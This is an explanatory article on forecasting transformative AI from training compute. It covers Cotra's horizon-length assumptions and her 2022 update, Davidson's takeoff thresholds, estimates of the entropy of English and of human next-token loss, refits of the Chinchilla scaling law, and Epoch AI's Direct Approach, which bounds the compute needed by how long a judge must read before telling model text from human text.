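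The true horizon of this task is a single step. To lengthen it, the researchers changed how the training algorithm assigned credit. They set the discount rate, which determines how much credit a reward gives to earlier actions, to

γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1)

and varied h from 1 to 256. At h = 1, γ is zero and each reward counts only towards the guess that earned it. At h = 256, γ is about 0.99, so a correct guess also gives credit to a long run of earlier guesses that had nothing to do with it. The algorithm has to average over more examples to see which guesses were good.

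The theory predicts how many more. Each training update is a noisy estimate of how the parameters should change, and its variance is approximately

Σ + Π × (h + 1/h − 2)

Σ is the noise in the task itself, and Π measures the noise from misplaced credit. The bracketed term is zero at h = 1 and then grows almost linearly with h. Doubling the number of samples per update cancels a doubling of the variance. The number of samples needed to reach a given accuracy should therefore be a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to h.

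Hilton and colleagues counted the guesses that networks of different sizes needed to reach 99% accuracy. The results closely followed a straight line, though less closely for larger networks and short horizons. At very short horizons, the number of guesses fell as the horizon lengthened. They thought poorly chosen training settings might have caused this.

They also looked at how the best model size, N, grows with the compute budget, C:

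N = k × C^m

Increasing the horizon mostly changed the coefficient k, not the exponent m, so it raised the compute associated with each model size by roughly the same factor. At long horizons the exponent appeared to fall somewhat, but the larger networks hadn't trained long enough for the measurement to be reliable.

This matters because Cotra had to extrapolate from small networks to one with 3 × 10^14 parameters. An error in an exponent grows with model size, while an error in a coefficient stays proportionally the same. If longer horizons raised α, the exponent in her data formula, from 0.8 to 0.9, a model with a million parameters would need 4 times as much data, and one with 3 × 10^14 parameters would need 28 times as much. The experiment gives some support to her decision to treat horizon as a simple multiplier.

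Hilton and colleagues also suggested a correction. Because part of the data requirement is fixed, the total grows in proportion to the horizon only when the horizon is long. If the fixed part is 100 times the data added by each step of horizon, going from 1 step to 100 raises the requirement from 101 units to 200. That roughly doubles it, whereas Cotra's formula would multiply it by 100. They did not know whether the fixed part is negligible for any realistic task.

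Their other experiments fit the idea that horizons matter in practice. To use compute efficiently, a model that plays Dota 2 has to train about 2,000 times longer than a model of the same size that labels digits with h = 1, although the exponents for the two tasks are very similar. Longer horizons are a plausible explanation, but the tasks differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the horizon.

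The digit experiment is much weaker evidence about language models. In most real tasks, an action changes what happens next, and a model may have to explore before it finds any reward, but neither is true of the digit task. The longest horizon was 256 steps, and all the networks started from scratch, so the experiment couldn't test whether learning from text reduces the need for long samples. It also can't show what horizon a transformative task has. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) nevertheless cites the result in support of adapting the length of language-model agents' training interactions to their ability. Newer research on scaling in reinforcement learning includes *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026), which found laws for two game environments that accurately predicted training runs with up to 100 times more compute.

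### Cotra's update in 2022

Cotra had already moved towards short horizons by the time this experiment appeared. In her 2022 update, she brought her median forward from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability of TAI by 2036 from 15% to 35%.

The most important reason was that she had lowered her bar for TAI. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. She now thought a model that could automate most AI research would probably be enough, because the resulting systems could quickly develop better ones. For example, if people needed ten years to build an AI scientist, AI developers that sped up the field tenfold could do it in one.

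This also changed the horizon she expected. Her case for long horizons had rested on meta-learning, the compute-intensive training that might let a model learn new skills as efficiently as a person. She had seen little evidence that it now required less compute. Language models could pick up a pattern from a few examples in a prompt, but people can do that almost immediately, so it wasn't evidence about skills that take people weeks to learn. However, she no longer thought the first transformative models would need to learn new skills that efficiently. They could work on code, which is plentiful and close to their training data.

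Cotra therefore gave more weight to short horizons and added a separate hypothesis for simply scaling up language models to about the size of a brain. This hypothesis uses a horizon of about one subjective second, compared with a median of 32 seconds in her original short range. At the growth rates in her 2020 report, that difference alone brings the forecast date forward by nearly four years. Moving to one second from the medium range's median of 8.8 hours would bring it forward by about 11 years. The new hypothesis allows for some reinforcement learning after pretraining, as long as it needs far less data.

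Cotra also found that she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. Correcting this shortens the timeline by about two and a half years. But Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla results suggested that data should grow in proportion to parameters, rather than to their 0.8 power as in Cotra's formula, which gave a brain-sized model about two samples per parameter. Chinchilla had trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Using that ratio would raise the computation required for training about tenfold and roughly cancel the gain.

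Some readers of the update were puzzled that a more efficient way to train models could make TAI look further away. This happens because Cotra first chose the model's size, based on the brain, and then estimated how much data it would need. A forecaster who started with a target loss would draw the opposite conclusion, because Chinchilla showed how to reach a given loss with less compute.

### Davidson's two thresholds

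Cotra's 2020 model also assumed that chips, algorithms and spending would follow fixed trends. In 2022 she thought that profitable AI would attract more investment and that AI systems might do some of the research themselves. She credited her Open Philanthropy colleague Tom Davidson with working out this idea in more detail, and he included it in a model of AI "takeoff" published in 2023.

Davidson kept the central quantity from Cotra's report, the compute needed to train a sufficiently capable AI with 2020 algorithms. He used it as the requirement for AI that can do all cognitive tasks, and added a lower requirement for AI that can do 20% of them, weighted by economic value.

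Suppose 20% automation takes 10^32 FLOP and full automation takes 10^36. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, AI would go from 20% to full automation in four years. In Davidson's model, however, growth speeds up during this period, as AI takes over part of the work of improving chips and algorithms and companies spend more on training. If this raised growth to a hundredfold a year, the transition would take two years. Tasks that still need people limit the acceleration, because research can't go much faster than its slowest essential steps.

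Horizon length can affect this forecast in two ways. If a longer horizon raises both requirements by the same factor, both thresholds come later but the gap between them stays the same. If only the hardest tasks need long-horizon training, the gap widens. For example, if the easiest fifth of tasks had a horizon of one second and the model for full automation needed one of about three hours, this difference alone would make the gap four orders of magnitude. In 2023 no AI system could do a fifth of all cognitive work, so Davidson could not measure either end of the gap and had to estimate it.

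## Estimating the loss that counts as human level, 1951 to 2026

Cotra and later Davidson derived the compute requirement from the size of the brain. A forecaster can instead start from the measured curve of how language models' loss falls as compute grows, and look for the point that matches human ability. But "human level" could refer to three different losses.

"Human-level loss" can refer to three different quantities. The first is the loss a person would score when predicting the next word of someone else's text. The second is the entropy of human text, the average surprise that would remain even for an ideal predictor. The third is the loss at which a model can do the work that people do. A forecast of transformative AI (TAI) requires the third, but it is the hardest to measure, and forecasters have sometimes substituted one of the others.

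A simple identity connects the first two. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses it to interpret scaling laws:

loss = H + KL

A predictor's average loss is the sum of H and KL. H is the entropy of the next token, given the text before it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from assigning probabilities that differ from the true ones. KL is never negative, so neither a person nor a model can have an average loss below H. Neither term measures how well a predictor does useful work.

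### People guessing letters and words

In 1951 Claude Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, estimated the entropy of English by having people guess passages from a biography of Thomas Jefferson one character at a time, choosing from 26 letters and the space. They saw the text so far and guessed until they were right, and the experimenter recorded how many guesses each character took. With 100 letters of context, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100.

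A second person who guessed in exactly the same order could rebuild the text from the guess counts, so the counts carry the same information as the text. If q_i is the share of letters that take i guesses, the entropy H lies between two limits:

Σ i(q_i − q_{i+1}) log₂ i ≤ H ≤ −Σ q_i log₂ q_i

Suppose a player gets 80% of letters on the first guess and the rest on the second. If every letter had two possible values with probabilities of 80% and 20%, the entropy would be 0.72 bits per letter. The guess counts would be the same if 60% of letters were certain and each of the other 40% was equally likely to be either of two letters, but the entropy would then be 0.4 bits per letter.

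With 100 letters of context, Shannon's lower and upper limits on the entropy of English were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, compared with about 4.8 for letters drawn at random. He warned of considerable sampling error. His proof of the lower limit also assumes an ideal predictor, which people are not, but he judged from rough calculations that this did not invalidate the limit.

Guess counts omit how confident the player was. In 1978 Cover and King therefore asked people to bet on the next letter. Twelve subjects spent an average of five hours each on 75 characters from the same biography. At odds that pay 27 times the stake, someone who puts a share b of their money on the right letter multiplies their capital by 27b. After n letters, their loss is

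log₂ 27 − (1/n) × log₂(final capital ÷ starting capital)

A player with a loss of 1.3 bits per letter would multiply their capital by about 11 with each letter. The information theorist Kontoyiannis gives Cover and King's estimates as 1.25 to 1.35 bits per character. These are the losses of human predictors, so the entropy itself could be lower.

Neither experiment used the tokens that language models predict. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people and models directly on web text. In the first game, 60 people made 18,530 guesses at the next token and got 29% right. GPT-3 got 56%, and even a model with 125 million parameters did better than every player. Practice made little difference. The seven people who made over 500 guesses, which takes about five hours, scored close to the average.

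Some of this gap may exist because the players were unfamiliar with how a tokenizer splits text. The gap shrank considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may have won because they store more general knowledge than people do.

The second game estimated human loss. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens, so the researchers showed players two at a time, the true next token and one that the model GPT-2 small had generated, and asked how likely each was. If h(x) is a player's probability for token x, and y is the true token, then

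h(y) = 1 ÷ Σ_x [h(x)/h(y)]

The ratios are enough to recover h(y), and a weighted sample of the more likely tokens can replace the full sum. Across 54 players and 120 prompts, people did worse than GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters.

This estimate could be wrong in either direction. The sampling method tends to underestimate loss, by up to half a bit per token in the researchers' tests. But players could choose from only 11 answers, and some found the scoring hard to understand, which would make their loss look too high. Shlegeris and colleagues concluded that human loss is high but that they had no good way to measure it precisely.

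They also rejected a 2020 presentation's estimate that human perplexity was 12 per word, against 20.5 for GPT-3. The human figure came from a study in which people rated how human a sentence sounded. The researchers fitted a curve to the ratings of several weak models and extended it far beyond those ratings to reach the human score.

Language models passed human level in this first sense with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, even though it wrote less coherently than people do. A low loss requires good probabilities for all reasonable continuations, including rare names and odd formatting, while writing requires producing only one. So a human guesser's loss is not a useful threshold for TAI.

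### Extrapolations from GPT-3 in 2020

Forecasters in 2020 did not have this experiment. In a discussion that year, *Where is human level on text prediction*, the writer Gwern Branwen assumed that human loss was about half of GPT-3's, or 0.86 against 1.73. Branwen then used a scaling formula for GPT-3 to find x, the required multiple of GPT-3's compute:

2.57 × (3,640x)^(−0.048) = 0.86

The answer is 2.2 million. Compute for the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months, and at that rate it would reach this level in 2027, which Branwen thought a little unlikely. Branwen also considered an estimate that the cost of a given level of performance halved every 16 months. At that rate, the date would be in the late 2040s if developers never spent more than the roughly $5 million that GPT-3 cost.

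Because the exponent is so small, the compute estimate depends heavily on the assumed human loss. Reaching a loss one third below GPT-3's would take about 4,700 times GPT-3's compute, compared with 2.2 million times for a loss one half below. The assumption was also weak. Lukas Finnveden, another forecaster, pointed out that Branwen had taken the human target from LAMBADA, a test of guessing single words from broad context, but had taken the rate of improvement from ordinary text, where loss falls more slowly. OpenAI had given a human score for LAMBADA without citing a source, and Shlegeris and colleagues suspect it was an educated guess.

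Finnveden's own method, in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, did not require an estimate of human-level loss. For each group of benchmarks, he fitted a trend of accuracy against loss, then used the 2020 scaling laws to project how loss would fall. He plotted accuracy against loss because the GPT-3 models had all trained on 300 billion tokens, so their sizes were a poor guide to what the same compute could achieve. He thought that roughly 10^27 FLOP might be enough to match the error rates of paid crowdworkers on the benchmarks most like next-word prediction, if progress continued as before. Finnveden (2023) collected his later checks of these trends against PaLM, PaLM-2 and GPT-4.

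This comes much closer to the loss at which a model can do human work. But it covers only tasks that have benchmarks, and a crowdworker's score on a short test is a low threshold for TAI.

### Reading the irreducible loss off a fit

Both extrapolations used formulas in which loss can fall to zero. Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, has a floor, E, which many people have interpreted as the entropy of text.

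Researchers never observe E. They search for the five constants that bring the formula closest to the final losses of the models they trained. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, repeated the search and got different constants:

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E (nats per token) | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
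| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 | 1,293.23 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. This gave them 240 usable training runs out of more than 400, with losses accurate to about 0.01.

They found two problems with the original fit. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over training runs instead of summing them, which made the fitting program stop before it reached the best constants. One of the lead authors confirmed this. The published paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the penalty for limited data by about 13% at 10^11 tokens.

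The early stop also explains why the original error bars were so narrow. Intervals that tight would have required around 600,000 training runs. The original constants implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla was trained on 20. The refit implies about 20, in line with the other two methods in the original paper. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later confirmed that the Chinchilla recommendation for balancing model size and data is robust.

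The correction matters more for E. A standard error of 0.03 gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.76 to 1.88, and the original 1.69 is four standard errors below the new estimate. Yet the two formulas give similar predictions for small models. Both predict a loss of 2.53 for a model with a billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, because the refit's higher irreducible loss is offset at this scale by a reducible loss that falls faster as models grow. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the original formula predicts a loss of 1.92, of which 0.23 is reducible, and the refit predicts 1.97, of which 0.16 is reducible. Halving the reducible loss takes 49 times as much compute under the refit, compared with 88 times under the original.

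Nuño Sempere argues in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* that E can apparently only be estimated along with the other four constants, so its estimate absorbs whatever error they leave.

The true uncertainty is probably larger than the standard error. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data, and looked for constants that fit at least as well as those from a standard search. They extended the resulting curves to 300 times the largest training compute. The compute required to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146 between the most and least optimistic curves. If effective compute grows fourfold a year, that is a difference of about two to three and a half years.

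Some of this spread comes from imperfect search, since the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the minimum. Better search would not remove all of it. On synthetic data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two sets of constants that both came within 1% of the best possible fit but gave compute estimates that differed by a factor of 75.

The choice of formula can move E even further. For *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025), Luo, Zheng and colleagues trained 117 models on computer code. The Chinchilla formula gave an irreducible loss of 0.22, while Farseer, a newer formula in which the benefit of more data depends on model size, gave zero. Farseer fitted slightly better, with an average error of 0.82% against 1.03%. On three larger training runs, its predictions were off by 1% or less, while the Chinchilla formula's were 1.7% to 3.5% too high.

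That is good evidence that 0.22 is too high a floor for code, but much weaker evidence that the floor is zero, which would make every programmer's choice of variable name predictable. More likely, models of this size are too far from the floor for it to be estimated from their losses. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, likewise found that choices about the formula, training setup and fitting method can lead to significantly different conclusions.

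### Whether the constant measures the entropy of language

Comparing E with Shannon's estimates requires converting it to bits per character. The refitted value of 1.82 nats per token is about 2.62 bits per token. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, report 4 to 5 characters per token for the models and texts they studied. If Chinchilla's tokenizer is similar, E is 0.52 to 0.66 bits per character, which is around the bottom of Shannon's range and about half of Cover and King's estimate.

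When Barnett proposed using E to forecast TAI, one reader objected that E is only the loss that one architecture, with one training method and one dataset, would approach in the limit, and that it need not be related to the entropy of language. Barnett agreed, but replied that if the models can represent a wide enough range of predictors, this limit should be the entropy of the data. The entropy of language is itself defined as the limit of better and better approximations. He accepted that real models probably don't reach this entropy, for example because they can read only a limited amount of context.

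If the best predictor an architecture can represent diverges from the true probabilities by δ, then the identity above gives E = H + δ. This leaves open how large δ is and whether H is a single number.

The tokenizer is the easiest part of the objection to answer, because most of its effect disappears once the loss is measured in bits per character or byte. But the objection is right about data, since E describes a particular mixture of text, and a mixture with more scientific papers or more code would have a different floor. Scheibner and colleagues found that poems are much less predictable than web pages or Wikipedia. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, measured 2.56 nats per token on 925 Reddit stories, well above Chinchilla's E, and found lower entropy in children's stories and higher entropy in poetry. Bhagia, Hofmann and colleagues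 (2023), in *Paloma*, tested models on 585 kinds of text and found that scaling improves almost all of them, but by different amounts.

The evidence on architecture favours Barnett. Scheibner and colleagues compared four models with different tokenizers and training data, and three of them had almost identical losses when given more than 1,000 characters of context. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) found that the rate at which uncertainty falls with more context does not depend on the architecture. This much agreement would be surprising if models differed greatly in δ. However, the four models Scheibner and colleagues compared were all Transformers, so they could all miss the same patterns in text.

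The limit on context is a more serious problem. Shannon thought that entropy levelled off after about 100 letters. Scheibner and colleagues found that loss per character on web text was still falling slowly after 10,000 characters, though it did seem to plateau for poetry. The web text result is consistent with an old conjecture that the entropy per character of a long enough text falls to zero. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) notes that entropy estimates converge extremely slowly, so it remains unclear whether such trends continue. If the fit is right, a floor fitted to models with short contexts is therefore best read as an upper limit on the entropy of that kind of text.

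*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (November 2026) extrapolated the losses of public models to a floor of 0.593 bits per byte, using contexts of 512 bytes. The best of these models, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base, had a loss of 0.638. If the estimate is right, only 7% of that model's loss is reducible. An error of 0.01 bits per byte in the floor would change the remaining distance by almost a quarter.

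## The bound from indistinguishability: Epoch's Direct Approach, 2023

Since loss never reaches the irreducible constant E, anyone who forecasts from it has to decide how close is close enough. In 2020 Cotra considered extrapolating performance directly, but dropped the idea because it was unclear which measure to extrapolate. In February 2023 Barnett and Besiroglu proposed a measure. In their method, which Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach, a model is close enough when an expert has to read a very long stretch of its text to tell that text apart from a person's.

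### Why imitation gives an upper bound

The method is based on the premise that a model is competent if its output cannot be distinguished from a competent human's. If a model's research papers were worse than a scientist's, a good enough judge could use the difference to identify them, so papers that no judge can identify must be at least as good. Turing's imitation game depends on the same idea. The reverse does not hold, since a program can be easy to recognise because it plays Go far better than people do.

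Perfect imitation would therefore be sufficient but not necessary for human-level work, so the compute it takes is an upper limit on what the work requires. Developers may find a way to automate good reasoning that takes less compute than copying how people do it. The research group Convergence Analysis, which published an explanation of the method in May 2024, adds that AI could also transform society by some route other than the chosen task. Epoch AI calls the bound "soft". Epoch is reasonably confident that the true requirement does not exceed the bound for a given set of inputs, but the inputs are also uncertain.

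Barnett and Besiroglu measure how well a model imitates a human expert by its k-performance, the average number of tokens a judge needs to reliably tell their outputs apart. The judge may use tools and take unlimited time. In chess, where the unit would be a move, a model with a k-performance of 250 against a grandmaster would be very hard to identify from a single game, because most games end well before move 250. For TAI, they chose writing scientific papers as the task, because they expected software would most likely become transformative by automating science.

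### How much text an ideal judge needs

Barnett and Besiroglu treat E as the entropy of human text, so the reducible loss is the KL divergence between the probability distribution of human text and the model's. The KL divergence also determines how quickly someone can tell two sources of text apart. *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* used this link in 2020 to study the detection of model-generated text.

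An ideal judge would know the exact probability that people, and the model, would write each token. The judge starts at even odds that a text is human and updates after every token. Suppose people would write a certain token next with probability 0.30 and the model with probability 0.25. If that token appears, the logarithm of the odds moves by ln(0.30/0.25) = 0.18 towards "human". Being 90% confident means odds of nine to one, and ln 9 is 2.20, so the judge would need about twelve such tokens in a row to become 90% confident.

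Real evidence points both ways, and the judge's average net gain per token is the KL divergence. If the judge stops at confidence γ and is right that often, the total evidence at the end is +ln(γ/(1 − γ)) with probability γ and the same amount in the wrong direction with probability 1 − γ. The average is (2γ − 1) × ln(γ/(1 − γ)). A result that the statistician Abraham Wald used in the 1940s says that this average equals the expected number of tokens times the average gain per token. So

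tokens needed ≈ (2γ − 1) × ln(γ/(1 − γ)) ÷ KL

At 90% confidence, the numerator is 0.8 × 2.20 = 1.76 nats. Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.23 nats per token with the original constants and 0.16 with the 2024 refit, so an ideal judge would identify its text after about 8 or 11 tokens, respectively.

The formula makes two approximations. It assumes that the judge's confidence is exactly at the threshold when the test stops, although the last token could push it well past. It also treats text as a stationary ergodic process, which means that the statistics of the text stay the same throughout and can be recovered from any long enough sample. The evidence then grows in proportion to the length of the text, even though each token depends on those before it. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that real language is neither stationary nor ergodic.

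### Human judges and the slowdown factor

No person could identify Chinchilla from eight tokens. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a human judge updates in the right direction but more slowly, by a constant called the slowdown factor:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + (log Bayes factor ÷ slowdown)

The Bayes factor is the evidence an ideal judge would draw from the text. With a slowdown of 50, a person needs 50 times as much text as the ideal judge, or roughly 400 to 550 tokens for Chinchilla. Epoch also describes a judge who notices only a fixed fraction of the evidence but uses it perfectly. A judge who notices one fiftieth has an average slowdown of 50.

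Nuño Sempere objected to the first version in his April 2023 *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, arguing that people who knew they were updating too slowly could simply update faster. He thought it more likely that judges sometimes read evidence as pointing the wrong way. He otherwise found the paper elegant and recommended it for publication.

The first complaint doesn't apply to the second version, because a judge can't make up for evidence they never noticed. Occasional misreading need not damage the method either. If each token carries little evidence, and a judge misreads its direction with probability e but allows for this, the amount of text needed rises by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2e)². A judge who misreads 43% of tokens would need about 50 times as much text. Systematic errors are more serious, because reading more text doesn't help a judge who mistakes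 a fault of the model for a human habit.

The slowdown also weakens the premise that indistinguishability implies competence, which is most convincing when the judge is ideal and would notice every defect. A judge with a slowdown of 50 misses most of the evidence and could miss the error that makes a paper wrong, such as a subtle gap in a proof. A higher slowdown lowers the compute requirement by accepting a worse judge, so a model that passes may be less competent at science.

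### A worked case

Suppose the chosen threshold is k = 10,000 tokens, the slowdown is 50 and the confidence is 90%. Turning the formula round gives the largest KL divergence the model may have:

KL = 50 × 1.76 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 0.0088 nats per token

The next step is to find the compute at which A/N^α + B/D^β falls to this value. For a training budget of C FLOP, the best number of parameters is

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α + β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β))

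and the number of tokens is D = C/(6N). Substituting these into the two penalties and solving for compute gives

C = 6 × (M/KL)^p, where M = A × (1 + α/β) × G^(−α) and p = (α + β)/(αβ)

The unrounded constants from Hoffmann and colleagues give an M of 814 and a p of 6.46. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives an M of 1,968 and a p of 5.61.

| Constants | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Effect of a tenfold change in k or slowdown |
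|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, as published (rounded) | 5.4 × 10^14 | 4.1 × 10^17 | 1.3 × 10^33 | 6.5 orders of magnitude |
| 2022, unrounded | 5.7 × 10^14 | 2.1 × 10^17 | 7 × 10^32 | 6.5 orders of magnitude |
| 2024 refit | 2.9 × 10^14 | 3.5 × 10^15 | 6 × 10^30 | 5.6 orders of magnitude |

The compute requirement is roughly 10^33 FLOP with the original constants and roughly 10^31 with the refit, a gap of more than a hundredfold between two fits to largely the same training runs. Most of the difference is in the amount of training data. The refit implies about 2,500 times as many tokens as Chinchilla's training set, and the unrounded 2022 constants imply about 150,000 times as many.

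The last column follows from the exponent p. A tenfold increase in k cuts the permitted KL to a tenth and so multiplies the required compute by 10^p, while a tenfold increase in the slowdown divides it by the same factor. With k at 100,000, the requirement rises to 2 × 10^39 FLOP under the unrounded constants and 2.5 × 10^36 under the refit. With k at 10,000 and a slowdown of 500, it falls to 2.5 × 10^26 and 1.5 × 10^25 respectively, both less than the compute used to train Grok 4. If effective compute grows fourfold a year, a tenfold change in either input moves the date by 9 to 11 years.

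K-performance, the length of text a judge needs to tell a model's output from human writing, grows slowly with compute. Ten times as much compute increases it by 43% with the unrounded 2022 constants and 51% with the refit.

Raising the confidence level lowers the compute requirement, which may seem odd. At 99% instead of 90%, the judge needs about 2.6 times as much evidence, so if k stays at 10,000 tokens, the model can be 2.6 times further from human text and still pass. The compute requirement then falls by a factor of about 430 with the unrounded constants and 200 with the refit. Barnett and Besiroglu used 90% for their chart of compute against k-performance, but they did not derive that level from anything about the task.

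### The elicited inputs

Barnett and Besiroglu obtained k and the slowdown by asking Epoch staff and averaging their answers. Both distributions are lognormal. The slowdown has a median of about 53, with 15th and 85th percentiles of 9.85 and 289. The median for k is about 21,000 tokens, with 15th and 85th percentiles of 3,129 and 141,714.

Epoch AI anchored k to the length of a scientific paper. The average paper in 2014 had 8.4 pages, which Epoch converted to about 5,600 tokens. The median k is nearly four times that length.

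With the unrounded 2022 constants, moving k from its 15th to its 85th percentile multiplies the compute requirement by nearly 10^11, and moving the slowdown between the same percentiles divides it by between 10^9 and 10^10. If the two inputs are independent, the middle 70% of the resulting distribution covers about 14 orders of magnitude, or 12 with the refit. In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett criticised Cotra's estimate for spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude. That range covers nearly her whole distribution, not just the middle 70%, so the Direct Approach isn't clearly more precise.

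The scaling law is also uncertain. Epoch AI's interactive model gives the exponents α and β a standard deviation of 0.05 each. In the worked case with the rounded constants, lowering β by one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.23, raises the compute requirement from about 10^33 to about 10^37 FLOP.

Barnett also described choosing the slowdown less formally, by judging how long a text Chinchilla could write coherently. Someone who thought it could write a tweet but not a short blog post would put the slowdown between 10 and 50. From this, Barnett concluded that TAI would probably take 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, with 10^40 as a reasonable hard limit. One reader put 10^30 and 10^35 into Davidson's takeoff model and got dates of 2029 and 2044.

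### Allowing for training runs that had already happened

The calculation gives some probability to requirements below 10^25 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest training run in early 2023. A reader of Barnett's post noticed that the model therefore gave a 12% chance that TAI already existed and only an 11% chance that it would arrive between then and 2027. Barnett replied that the inputs came from what he would expect TAI to need, before considering whether it would already exist, and that 12% was not so bad for an estimate made this way.

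Cotra handled the same problem by cutting off part of her distribution and rescaling the rest. Barnett and Besiroglu thought a sharp cut at 10^25 FLOP would be unnatural, because learning that 10^25 isn't enough should also make us more doubtful that 2 × 10^25 is. They treated the arrival of TAI as a random event that becomes more likely each year as training runs grow, with a rate proportional to a power of compute.

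The interactive model sets that power to 0.3. It assumes eight years with training runs of 10^17 FLOP, two years at 10^23 and one year at 10^25, all without TAI. Suppose the rate reaches one arrival a year when training compute equals the requirement T. Then the chance of seeing no TAI in those eleven years is

exp(−[8 × (10^17/T)^0.3 + 2 × (10^23/T)^0.3 + (10^25/T)^0.3])

This chance is 0.2% if T is 10^23 FLOP, 22% if T is 10^25, 68% if T is 10^27 and 95% if T is 10^30. Epoch AI multiplies each requirement's original probability by this chance and then rescales, which almost removes the lowest values and leaves the high ones nearly unchanged. The exponent of 0.3 only controls how gradual the transition is, and Epoch AI chose it for that purpose. Barnett and Besiroglu say they used this procedure because they lacked a principled one.

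The method gives an upper bound, but a forecast needs a central estimate, so Epoch AI made a second adjustment in July 2023. It multiplied each requirement's distance from 10^25 FLOP, measured in orders of magnitude, by 5/7, so that 10^32 becomes 10^30. Epoch AI chose this fraction by judgement, without deriving it. It thought the bound was unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high if models of the current type remained dominant.

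### The 2023 forecast

In mid-2023, Epoch AI's interactive model, with its default settings, gave a median date of 2036 for TAI and a 70% probability of TAI by 2050. Rose Hadshar, who worked with the Forecasting Research Institute, got these figures by averaging five runs of the model. Epoch AI warned that the output illustrates what an extrapolation would predict and should not be taken as its staff's overall view.

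Hadshar then kept the requirement but replaced the growth rates and current spending with estimates from a 2022 forecasting tournament. With inputs from superforecasters, people with strong records in general forecasting, the median moved to 2065 and the model gave a 53% chance of TAI by 2070. With inputs from experts, the median moved to 2052 and the chance was 65%. When asked directly, the superforecasters put the chance at 3.75% and the experts at 16%. Their question was about a 15% rise in world output within a year, which requires more than a model that can write good papers. But the size of the gap suggests that many of them would not have accepted the Direct Approach as a way to get from compute to economic effects.

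Convergence Analysis varied the assumptions that link loss to capability in Epoch AI's model. By May 2024, Epoch AI had revised its growth rates and the default median was 2033. Raising both ends of the range for k tenfold moved the median to 2057. Changing the slowdown's 10th to 90th percentile range from 6.6–433 to 5–100 moved it to 2039. A range of 2–5, which describes judges almost as good as the ideal one, moved it to 2076. Changes in the opposite direction had little effect because the model assumed that TAI had not yet arrived, so the median could not move much earlier.

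Convergence Analysis also put the refitted scaling law into Epoch AI's separate notebook, which uses somewhat different assumptions. The median requirement fell from 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP and the median date from 2054 to 2044. Restoring the five outlying training runs that Besiroglu and colleagues had excluded gave 10^33 FLOP and 2040. The hundredfold drop is close to the difference in the worked case, so it follows from the formula and doesn't depend on one choice of k and slowdown.

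### Human text and model text

The derivation above treated two different KL divergences as one. Pretraining loss is averaged over text that people wrote, so it measures how badly the model predicts human text. A judge trying to identify the model reads text that the model wrote, and gains evidence at a rate that depends on how unlikely people would be to write it. Barnett and Besiroglu's formulas keep the two quantities separate, but a scaling law gives only the divergence on human text.

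The difference is negligible when the model is slightly wrong everywhere. If an event has probability 0.30 for people and 0.25 for the model, the divergence is 0.0064 nats on human text and 0.0062 on the model's own text. The difference is much larger for rare, glaring mistakes. Suppose a model makes a certain blunder once every 1,000 tokens, whereas people make it once in a million. On human text this adds only 0.0010 nats per token to the loss, because the blunder almost never appears there and the model merely gives slightly too little probability to everything else. On the model's own text the divergence is 0.0059, six times as large. If the whole gap between the model and people were of this kind, and the ratio stayed at six as models improved, the estimated compute requirement would be four to five orders of magnitude too low.

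The problem is worse with a human reader who recognises the blunder at once, because they will catch the model after about 1,000 tokens on average. The formula predicts about 89,000, using the measured loss and a slowdown of 50. Sempere raised a related worry about outputs that are nearly all convincing but contain an occasional giveaway, such as badly drawn hands in AI art, though he expected the error to be small.

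This objection undermines the claim to an upper bound, since indistinguishability could require much more compute than the formula implies. It matters less for the original question if the trait that gives the model away has nothing to do with competence. An odd turn of phrase every few pages would reveal a model without making its research worse, while a false citation every few pages would reveal the model and also make its research worse.

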